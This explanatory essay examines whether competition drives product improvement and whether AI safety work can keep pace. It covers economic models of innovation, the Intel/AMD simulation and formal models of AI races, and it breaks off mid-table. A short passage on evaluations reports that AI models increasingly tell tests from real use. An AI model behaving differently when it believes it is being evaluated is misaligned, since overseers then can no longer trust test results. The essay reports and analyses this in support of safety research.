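# Competitive pressure in technology: why no product stays good enough, and whether AI safety can keep pace

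## The claim and the terms it needs

Competitive pressure is the pressure a firm faces from rivals who could take its customers. A bakery or a bank may respond with lower prices or friendlier staff, while a technology firm more often responds by improving its product. Many people in the technology industry believe no product stays good enough for long.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expressed that belief in his shareholder letter for 2017, which Amazon released in April 2018. He wrote that customers are "divinely discontent". Their expectations only go up, and "yesterday's 'wow' quickly becomes today's 'ordinary'". He attributed this to human nature. He also thought the cycle was speeding up, perhaps because a shopper with a phone can read reviews and compare prices in seconds. Lashinsky (2018), in *What To Glean From Jeff Bezos’ Annual Shareholder Letter*, wrote that Bezos's letters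 had replaced Warren Buffett's as the text every entrepreneur reads.

The letter states the claim but is weak evidence for it. Bezos offers no data on expectations, and when he extends the point from retail to most other industries, he writes only "I sense". He notes that Amazon had come first in the American Customer Satisfaction Index eight years running, but a rank only compares firms with each other in a single year, so Amazon could have come first each time whether or not customers' standards were rising. A chief executive who has to explain heavy spending to shareholders also has a reason to describe his customers as insatiable. In its letter for 2021, Amazon applied the phrase to itself, as a company "divinely discontented with customer experiences", which sounds more like a motto for staff than an observation about buyers.

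Bezos also conflates two causes of customer dissatisfaction. People may tire of whatever they have, in which case even a monopolist will face dissatisfied customers. Or they may want more because they see a better offer elsewhere on their phones, which can only happen if there is a rival.

### Three links

Applied to AI, the claim is really a chain of three statements, and each can be true or false:

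1. Buyers' standards rise with what sellers give them.
2. Rivalry between sellers turns those standards into fast improvement.
3. In AI, the same rivalry outruns safety work.

People do stop wanting more from some products. Hardly anyone wants a better stapler, for example. Even when customers' standards rise, a firm without serious rivals can ignore their complaints, and firms with rivals may compete on price or advertising instead of improving the product.

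The statement about AI depends less on the other two than it seems to. Developers might hurry because investors, governments or their own scientists want to be first, even if most customers would be content with last year's model. Weaker demand would then slow them very little. Safety work could also keep up despite insatiable buyers and fierce rivalry, if customers paid extra for safe products or the law required every firm to pass the same tests.

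### Terms from economics and psychology

*Satisfaction* is how good a user says a product is, which can differ from its *value*, or what it is worth to that user. Someone may rate their home internet connection five out of ten and still turn down several hundred dollars to go a month without it. A product may therefore be getting more useful even when its satisfaction score is flat.

The mismatch arises partly because people judge a product against a *reference point*, the quality they have come to expect. A parcel that takes two days delights a customer used to waiting a week and annoys one used to next-day delivery. Psychologists use a separate term, *hedonic adaptation*, for the way the pleasure or displeasure of a change fades as people get used to it. Adaptation alone doesn't prove Bezos right, since someone may have stopped enjoying their two-year-old phone and still feel no need for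 another.

That phone is a *durable good*, a product that lasts for years, so its maker competes with the units it has already sold. A washing machine manufacturer's toughest competition, for example, may be the machine it sold to the same household eight years ago. A new model has to be enough of an improvement that people will replace a machine that still works.

A *race* is competition in which arriving first brings an extra reward. Bakeries compete without racing, because the second-best bakery in town still sells bread. Two drivers heading for the last free space in a car park are racing, because whoever arrives even a second earlier gets the space. If one of them speeds up and nearly hits a pedestrian, the danger to the pedestrian is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. The driver weighs the parking space against the risk to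 his own car, but may ignore the risk to the pedestrian.

### How developers make, test and sell an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the making of a model in stages. Developers first collect and clean data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* that it uses public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that its users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple computing units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called the model's *weights*. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then makes the model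 useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and keep testing until it meets their specification. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Followers can spend far less by *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to the same report, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't carry the student past the best existing model, but it helps followers catch up. The contest is less of a race if followers can copy the leader, because being first is then worth less.

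Before releasing a model, developers run *evaluations*, which test what it can do or tends to do. Many publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to persuade the model to break its rules, malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, invented facts, and deception of users. It also includes tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

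OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks, requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

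Good test results only partly predict what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in real use, and says models now distinguish the two settings more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

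Companies often release AI models in stages. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of one such release on 3 September, along with OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best. A limited set of organisations got it immediately, and paying subscribers and software makers were to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. Free users may wait longer. When OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in November, it started with the more expensive plans and gave no date for free users, according to the Polish site Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

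Developers sell access in two main ways. One is a monthly subscription: Meta's assistant Muse costs $20 or $100 in the United States, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). The other is an *API*, a connection through which another company's software sends requests to the model and pays by the *token*, a fragment of text no longer than a word or so. The technical blog behind TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collected these prices from the vendors' own pages:

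| Developer | Model | Released in November 2026 | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9th | $8 / $40 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10th | $2 / $10, doubling on 1 December |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16th | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17th | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17th | $2 / $10 |

All five have closed weights, so customers rent access to the model and can't keep a copy the way they would keep a washing machine. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and anyone whose software still depends on it will have to switch to another model, even if they are satisfied with GPT-5. By contrast, anyone can download and keep an *open-weight* model, and the developer can't recall it.

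*Frontier developers* are the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba compete with them, partly on price. The lead changes hands. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model performance, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. That count includes small, cheap versions as well as flagships, so it measures how often firms release models but shows little about how fast the best model improves.

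A great deal of money depends on which AI company is ahead. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It describes the two companies as battling for business customers, even though both have said that a slower pace would make sense.

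### What safety work consists of

*Safety work* is the testing, alignment research, security and monitoring that developers do to prevent harm from an AI system. Testing includes the evaluations above and threat modelling, in which staff work out who might misuse a model and how. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model do what its makers and users intend. Security measures protect the weights from theft and keep a model under test from reaching systems it should not access. After release, developers monitor the model for misuse and failures that the tests missed.

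No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several across training, deployment and later monitoring. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

Competition may not affect all of this work in the same way. A model that invents fewer facts is safer and easier to sell, so rivalry may well encourage that improvement. A filter that stops a model from helping a hacker mostly protects outsiders, and it sometimes blocks honest customers. TecAdmin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, its safeguards on GPT-6.2 restrict some legitimate security testing, while Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 as blocking about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. Fewer mistaken blocks can come from a more accurate filter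 or from a laxer one, and a customer would have trouble telling which. If rivalry does damage safety work, it is more likely to damage the work that protects outsiders, because the benefit of that work is an externality.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. This is an expert judgement, and it does not specify how strong the pressure is or how often speed does take priority.

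### What each kind of evidence can show

The same report describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven. Some harms already have solid empirical support, while for others researchers rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. The three links in the claim about competition need a similar mix of evidence, and it is easy to expect too much from any one kind.

A theoretical model shows what follows from assumptions. An economist might assume two firms, a prize for finishing first and a risk of disaster that grows as the firms hurry, and then calculate how much care each firm will take. If the algebra is right, anyone who disputes the result has to dispute an assumption. But the algebra can't establish that OpenAI and Anthropic face that prize or that risk.

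Experiments can show causation in a small setting. If researchers randomly assign people to compete or work alone, and the competitors cut more corners, the researchers have good reason to attribute the difference to competition. But the participants may be students playing for a few dollars over an hour, and the experiment doesn't show how far the finding applies to a company with thousands of staff, lawyers and a reputation to lose.

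Market data cover real firms at full scale but seldom show what caused what. Anthropic's November release cut the price of its top Fable model from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the same cut from the same starting price. This looks like rivalry, but the dates and prices would also fit if OpenAI had chosen its price weeks earlier or if cheaper computing had lowered both companies' costs.

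A single case can show that something happens, but not how often. If a developer holds back a finished model while rivals advance, then companies don't always give in to competition, and an accident after a hurried launch shows that competition can do harm. The known cases in AI are also a skewed sample, because companies chose to disclose many of them and outsiders know little about how companies use their most advanced models internally.

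## Why standards rise and how rivalry improves products, in theory

A simple model shows how a product can keep improving while its users grow no happier. Let satisfaction be the product's quality minus the quality its user expects. In each period, the user's expectation closes a fixed share, *a*, of this gap, and the maker raises quality by a fixed amount, *g*. Satisfaction in the next period is then (1 − *a*) times current satisfaction, plus *g*. It settles at *g*/*a*, where each improvement only offsets the satisfaction lost as expectations rise.

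Suppose, using invented numbers, that quality rises by 10 points a period and expectations close half the gap, so *g* = 10 and *a* = 0.5. Satisfaction settles at 20. In the table below, the maker stops improving the product after period 2.

| Period | Quality | Expectation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 105 | 5 |

In period 4 the product is better than in period 1, but its user is a quarter as satisfied. Satisfaction in this model depends on the pace of improvement. A maker who doubles the pace to 20 points a period eventually raises satisfaction to 40, but has to keep up that pace forever to hold it there.

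The model only shows what Bezos's claim would imply if it were true. It takes experiments to find out whether people adapt like this and how fast. The value of *a* could be high for phone cameras and close to zero for staplers.

The model also leaves out rivals, and without them falling satisfaction is fairly harmless to the firm. Satisfaction sinks towards zero and stays there, meaning the product is what users expect and they are indifferent to it. Suppose instead that expectations follow the best product on the market rather than the one the user owns, and that a rival keeps improving by 10 points a period after the maker in the table stops. Satisfaction with the stalled product then goes from 20 to 10, 0 and −10, and keeps falling. Once it is negative, users are annoyed, and they have a better product to switch to.

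### What a monopolist stands to lose

Those users can leave only if somebody has developed a better product, and economists have long disagreed about whether rivalry encourages that. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) trace the history of the dispute in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition reduces the profits that reward an inventor. If rivals copy a new product immediately, its price falls to the cost of making it, and the inventor can't recover the money spent on research. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist also has a reason to hold back from innovating, because its new product would take sales from its old one.

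Suppose an incumbent earns $60 million a year from the only product on the market, and somebody could develop a better one. These are the annual profits, in millions of dollars and again invented:

| Who sells the new product | Incumbent's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 100 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 20 | 50 |

If the incumbent is sure that nobody else can launch the new product, launching it raises its profit from 60 to 100, a gain of 40. The newcomer would earn only 50 from the same invention, but all of that would be a gain because it has no old profits to give up. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. In Arrow's own comparison, the innovator takes over the whole market, so the newcomer would gain the full 100 and the difference would be larger.

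Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that few incumbents are so safe. If this one expects the newcomer to launch the product, doing nothing leaves it with 20 instead of 60. Launching first would earn it 100, so it has 80 at stake against the newcomer's 50 and should be willing to spend more to launch first. The same holds whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors combined (here 100 against 70), which is normal because competitors undercut each other's prices.

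The two arguments are compatible. Innovating is worth 40 to the incumbent when it sees no threat from a newcomer and 80 when it does, even if the newcomer never sells a unit.

The conclusion that the incumbent will win is less certain. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that it depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent. With the profits above, a newcomer that got the patent could sell it to the incumbent for anything between 50 and 80, and both would be better off. The incumbent then doesn't need to outspend a newcomer that is better at research, because it can wait and buy the patent.

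Arrow's ranking has exceptions too. He was writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a secure monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when a new product competes with an old one. In its model, this happens when the new product is of higher quality than the old one. In the table's example, the monopolist would have the stronger incentive if the incumbent fought back hard enough to hold the newcomer's profit to 30, below the monopolist's gain of 40.

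So theory alone can't settle whether incumbents or newcomers innovate more. Griffith and Van Reenen report that the economist Igami found incumbents in the hard-disk industry innovated less than newcomers between 1981 and 1998. The incumbents had lower costs and strong reasons to innovate first, but their reluctance to cannibalise their own products, the replacement effect, outweighed both. The finding covers only one industry, though, and the estimate rests on a model of how the firms made their decisions.

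Firms may also fail to maximise profit. Griffith and Van Reenen recall John Hicks's quip that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". If managers prefer an easy time to a large profit, a rival can speed up improvement just by making them afraid of bankruptcy.

### Level rivals and laggards

Most technology markets already have several firms, and more competition can affect each firm differently depending on who is ahead. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models this with two firms in every industry. Each innovation moves a firm one step up a technology ladder. A leader can never get more than one step ahead, because if it climbs again, the laggard automatically copies the leader's previous technology. The two firms in an industry are therefore always either level or one step apart.

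In the model, firms with equally advanced technology can collude to keep prices up, and more competition means less collusion. When collusion breaks down, these firms earn less, but the profit from getting a step ahead stays the same, so they innovate more. A laggard puts less effort into innovating, because innovating can only bring it level with its rival, and fiercer competition has made being level less profitable.

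The overall effect depends on how industries divide between the two states. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and laggards catch up quickly, so most industries are level at any given time and a bit more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is already fierce, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries are split and still more competition mainly discourages laggards. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, forming an *inverted U* on a graph.

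The mathematics is short. Write π for the leader's profit and *h* for the rate at which laggards catch up by free copying. Competition, *c*, runs from 0.5 (full collusion between level firms) to 1 (none). Then:

- each level firm innovates at the rate *n* = √(*h*² + 2*c*π) − *h*
- a laggard innovates at the rate √(*h*² + *n*² + 2π) − *h* − *n*, on top of its free copying

With invented values of π = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, the formulas give:

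| Competition | Rate of each level firm | Rate of a laggard | Share of time with a leader | Innovations per period, whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

Innovation peaks in the middle, but only about 2 percent above the two ends. Level firms at the bottom of the table innovate nearly 60 percent faster than those at the top, but the laggards cancel out most of that difference. Other values give a steeper hump, or a curve that only rises or only falls.

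Aghion and colleagues tested whether real industries follow such a curve, using data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by one minus the industry's average profit margin. Across 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year, patenting rose with competition until margins had shrunk to about 5 percent, then fell. The typical industry was close to this peak, with many industries on either side.

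The causation behind this correlation could easily run the other way, since a successful invention raises a firm's margins. The researchers therefore used changes in competition that had no obvious connection to invention: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Single Market and the remedies that Britain's competition authority imposed on particular industries. These changes affected some industries earlier or more strongly than others. The hump still appeared, and it was steeper where firms were technologically close. Technology gaps between firms were also wider in more competitive industries, as the model implies.

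That is a fairly good record for a simple model. But when the researchers replaced patents with research spending, for which they had far fewer observations, the hump was no longer statistically significant. Patents are also an imperfect measure of how much products improved for buyers.

Later studies have disagreed about the British result. Griffith and Van Reenen list support from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa. Using American data, Hashmi found that innovation fell as competition rose, and suggested that British firms might be closer to one another in technology than American ones. In Spain, Beneito and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition, and argued that laggards facing bankruptcy may innovate to survive. Correa re-examined the original analysis and found a break in 1982, when the United States set up an appeals court that hears patent cases.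 Innovation rose with competition before the break, but the two were unrelated afterwards. Correa therefore argued that the hump came from a badly specified model.

Studies of Chinese import competition have also produced conflicting results. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen found that firms in 12 European countries patented more when their industries faced Chinese competition, while Autor and colleagues found that American firms patented less. Economists on both sides have suggested that the inverted U explains the difference, because European markets were initially less competitive and so still on the rising side of the curve. That may be right, but an inverted U can fit almost any finding unless researchers establish beforehand which side of the curve an industry is on.

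Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is positive more often than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this is not a neutral verdict, but it fits Igami and Uetake's study of the hard disk industry from 1996 to 2016. They estimate that innovation rises as an industry goes from one firm to two and from two to three, but the benefit of having more than three firms is unclear.

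The model is useful for AI because it distinguishes level firms from laggards. Frontier developers keep overtaking one another, so they are close to the level case, where competition does the most to increase research. A developer that has fallen well behind might respond to the same pressure by cutting its research.

### Intel with and without AMD

In the model with the hump, a monopolist would never innovate. That seems wrong for Intel, which had most of the market for computer processors in the 1990s and kept making them faster. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examines what changes when the product is durable and customers already own one.

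The data covered Intel and its smaller rival AMD for the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004. The two firms sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers. Standard speed tests measured quality directly, which is much better than counting patents, and by that measure performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. The data also included prices, production costs, research budgets and household surveys of the processors people already owned. People upgraded every 3.3 years on average, and by 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements.

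In Goettler and Gordon's model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Spending more on research makes success more likely, and each success makes the firm's processor 20 percent better. A firm that is behind can improve more easily because it can learn from the leader. Buyers compare the processors on sale with the one they own and decide whether to upgrade now or wait, knowing that processors will keep improving and that the price of a given speed will keep falling.

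Goettler and Gordon used this behaviour to estimate the model's seven unknowns, including how much buyers care about speed and how productive each firm's research is. They searched for the values that made a simulated industry resemble the real one on 15 measures, such as average prices and rates of improvement. By their estimates, a buyer would pay about $51 more for a processor that was 20 percent faster and lasted four years, and $194 more for Intel's brand than for AMD's.

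They then took AMD out of the model and simulated the industry again. They also tried a market with two identical Intels.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two Intels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |
| Industry profits, discounted total | $408 billion | $567 billion | $400 billion |
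| Consumer surplus, discounted total | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $3,012 billion |

Without AMD, Intel's only serious rival, quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster. That gain is small, about 62 improvements in 100 quarters instead of 60, and the industry would have spent twice as much on research. It is more striking that Intel would not have slowed down without AMD. Buyers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because they would have paid about 50 percent more.

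Like the washing machine manufacturer, Intel has to keep improving its product, especially since processors don't wear out. The processor a buyer already owns sets the standard, as expectations did in the small model at the start of this section, and each upgrade raises it. Buyers don't have to get bored for this to happen, because even someone still delighted with an old processor won't pay for a new one that is no better.

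A monopolist competes only with its own past sales, but it can charge much more for each improvement. With AMD in the market, part of the reward goes to buyers as lower prices, and Intel invests less. Two identical Intels would compete even harder on price and improve their products even more slowly. When Goettler and Gordon made the simulated firms set prices without considering future upgrades, the duopoly instead improved its products slightly faster than the monopoly.

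The 4.2 percent difference comes entirely from the simulation, because AMD was in the market throughout and the data contain no period of monopoly to compare with. The model also allows each firm only one product at a time. It fails a standard statistical test, which Goettler and Gordon acknowledge and describe as typical for models of this type. A modest change in the assumptions could plausibly remove a difference as small as 4.2 percent. The $12 billion loss to buyers seems more reliable, since it comes mainly from a large rise in prices.

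Goettler and Gordon also worked out when the result reverses. A monopolist innovates more slowly if enough people are buying their first computer, because it doesn't have to outdo a machine they already own. The duopoly also innovates faster if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, although the estimates for processors are far from that case.

The effect of rivalry on innovation also depends on how much followers copy from the leader. A leader gains little by pulling ahead if a follower learns a lot from it, but a follower that learns nothing eventually gives up, and the leader then reduces its effort. Between these extremes, when followers learn 30 to 40 percent as much as the estimates for processors imply, two identical firms innovate up to 11 percent faster than a monopolist.

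When Goettler and Gordon adapted their model to goods that buyers use up at once, growing competition discouraged laggards, as in the earlier account. But with durable goods, it led both laggards and level firms to innovate more, at least until products became such close substitutes that the market had room for only one firm.

All this makes it risky to apply the Intel result to AI. Most customers of frontier developers rent access to a model, so a new model doesn't have to compete with one they already own. A monopolist renting out an AI model would collect its fees whether or not it improved the model, so Arrow's replacement effect would apply in full. Open-weight models are more like processors because people keep them. If only one frontier developer remained, the study of Intel would give little reason to expect it to keep up the present pace for the sake of its customers.

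### Planned obsolescence

A firm can make owners buy again by shortening the lives of its past products instead of outdoing them. This practice, called *planned obsolescence*, means designing a product to wear out sooner than it has to, or withdrawing the parts or software it needs. It takes something away from the owner, whereas a better processor makes the old one look slow but leaves it working exactly as before.

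Goettler and Gordon don't let the firms in their model choose how long a processor lasts, but they did simulate processors that lose as much as 20 percent of their quality each quarter. Profits rose and innovation fell, because owners bought replacements anyway and firms had less need to persuade them to upgrade. Higher prices and slower improvement left buyers worse off, more so under monopoly than under duopoly.

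Yet real processors hardly wear out. Goettler and Gordon suggest that Intel and AMD face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Both firms would earn more if all processors were less durable. But if Intel made its processors fail after two years and AMD didn't, buyers would have a reason to choose AMD. Rivalry may therefore protect buyers from planned obsolescence even in an industry where it doesn't speed up innovation.

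A firm that runs its product on its own computers can withdraw it at any time, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-5. Retiring the model would free computing power for newer ones, so it isn't necessarily planned obsolescence. Retiring a model to sell upgrades would also be risky, because customers who have to rebuild their software around a new model may choose one from Anthropic or Google.

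## When firms racing to build AI neglect safety, in theory

In the previous section's models, the worst outcome for Intel is a poor return on its research spending. A model of whether competition outpaces safety work also needs to include a danger that grows when firms hurry and a choice about how much care they take.

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several models of firms racing to build AI. In most of them, competition makes AI more dangerous, but in a few it delays risky releases or makes firms spend more on safety. None of the models is based on data about AI accidents.

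### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

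A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

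- its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*
- its own AI becomes riskier by *ε*, which matters only if it wins, so it loses *ε*/*n*

Every team has a reason to reduce safety as long as the gain from doing so is larger than the loss. Teams stop at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where gain and loss are equal, or never start if that number is 1 or more. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

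According to the formula, teams take less care when they dislike each other more and when *μ* is small, meaning that skill matters little compared with cutting corners. They also take less care when more teams compete, because each is then less likely to win, and the danger of its own AI matters to it only if it wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

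| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by *Δ* and chooses a safety level *s*, which is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster. The runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and its AI would then avoid disaster with about that probability. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the enmity between the teams and equals 1 at its maximum. That is the better choice only if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.1 therefore chooses a safety level of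 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

The danger is greatest when teams are close together. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, makes the same point more generally in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he describes competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with what it invests in winning. Extra effort can change that chance a lot for firms that are neck and neck, but changes it little for a firm far ahead or far behind. In Aghion and colleagues' model, competition increases research most among level firms, as frontier developers roughly are, but in a race to build AI such firms also have the most reason to cut corners.

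Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters enough, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The result about information also depends on the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a later one in which publishing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

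The table also assumes that losing is as bad as a disaster. A team that believes this gives up nothing by risking a disaster when it would otherwise lose. But a company that comes second in AI may still have customers and valuable shares, so losing may be less bad than a disaster. Halving the enmity in the first row would reduce the risk with five teams from 60 to 20 percent.

### Racing for a prize with a negative value

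In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first, but its AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

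Splitting the industry into more firms raises the risk, even if total resources stay the same, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. That makes the result more worrying than if new firms brought in more money. In this model, a merger could reduce the risk even if no one spent more on safety.

Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, meaning that the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, outweigh the possible gains. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two firms, a working AGI is worth 100 to whichever builds it, and each firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part. The two outcomes are equally likely.

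| Who builds AGI | Expected value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The firm itself | −25 |
| Its rival | −75 |

A firm that expects its rival to build AGI would rather get there first and lose 25 than stay out and lose 75. If both race and have equal chances, each can expect to lose 50. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, but neither can prevent it by quitting. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda similarly explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so they may as well race and hope to win.

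This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, build the technology anyway and ask governments to regulate it. A rule that binds every company would get them out of a race that none can leave on its own. They may also have a less admirable motive, since regulation can protect established firms from newcomers, and they would make the same speeches for either reason.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are racing. Extra resources reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms then spend enough of them on safety, but increase it when there are more.

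Jensen and colleagues find a similar split when they vary the price of computing power. The firms in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and safety may become harder to achieve as performance improves. The effect of cheaper computing depends on what happens when identical firms double their spending on both. If the extra safety work makes up for the extra danger of a more powerful system, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely. Otherwise, it makes one more likely.

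They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make the risk of disaster as small as desired. Its rivals can no longer keep up, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely if it only intensifies the race. Both papers therefore offer some support for having fewer, richer developers, although buyers would probably be worse off, as they are in the simulated processor market without AMD.

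### When rivals can watch and respond

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

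The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate may rise as the frontier moves further ahead.

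Each firm's profit rises by *α* for every unit of its own capability and falls by *β* for every unit of its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and there is no danger.

Suppose that the firms start level at the threshold and that:

- they discount future profits at 10 percent a year
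- profits grow by 6 percent a year when both race
- *g* is 0.5, so pacing halves that growth to 3 percent
- the hazard rate is 5 percent a year anywhere above the threshold

Racing forever is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + 0.05), or 11.1 times current annual profit, while pacing forever is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3 times. Both firms are better off pacing, because they give up 3 points of growth to remove a 5 percent hazard. If the hazard were 3 percent, racing and pacing would be worth the same, and below that racing would be worth more.

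But a firm controls only its own speed. Suppose the 6 percent growth comes from *α* = 0.12 and *β* = 0.06, and each firm has to choose one speed forever. These are the values to a firm, again as multiples of current annual profit:

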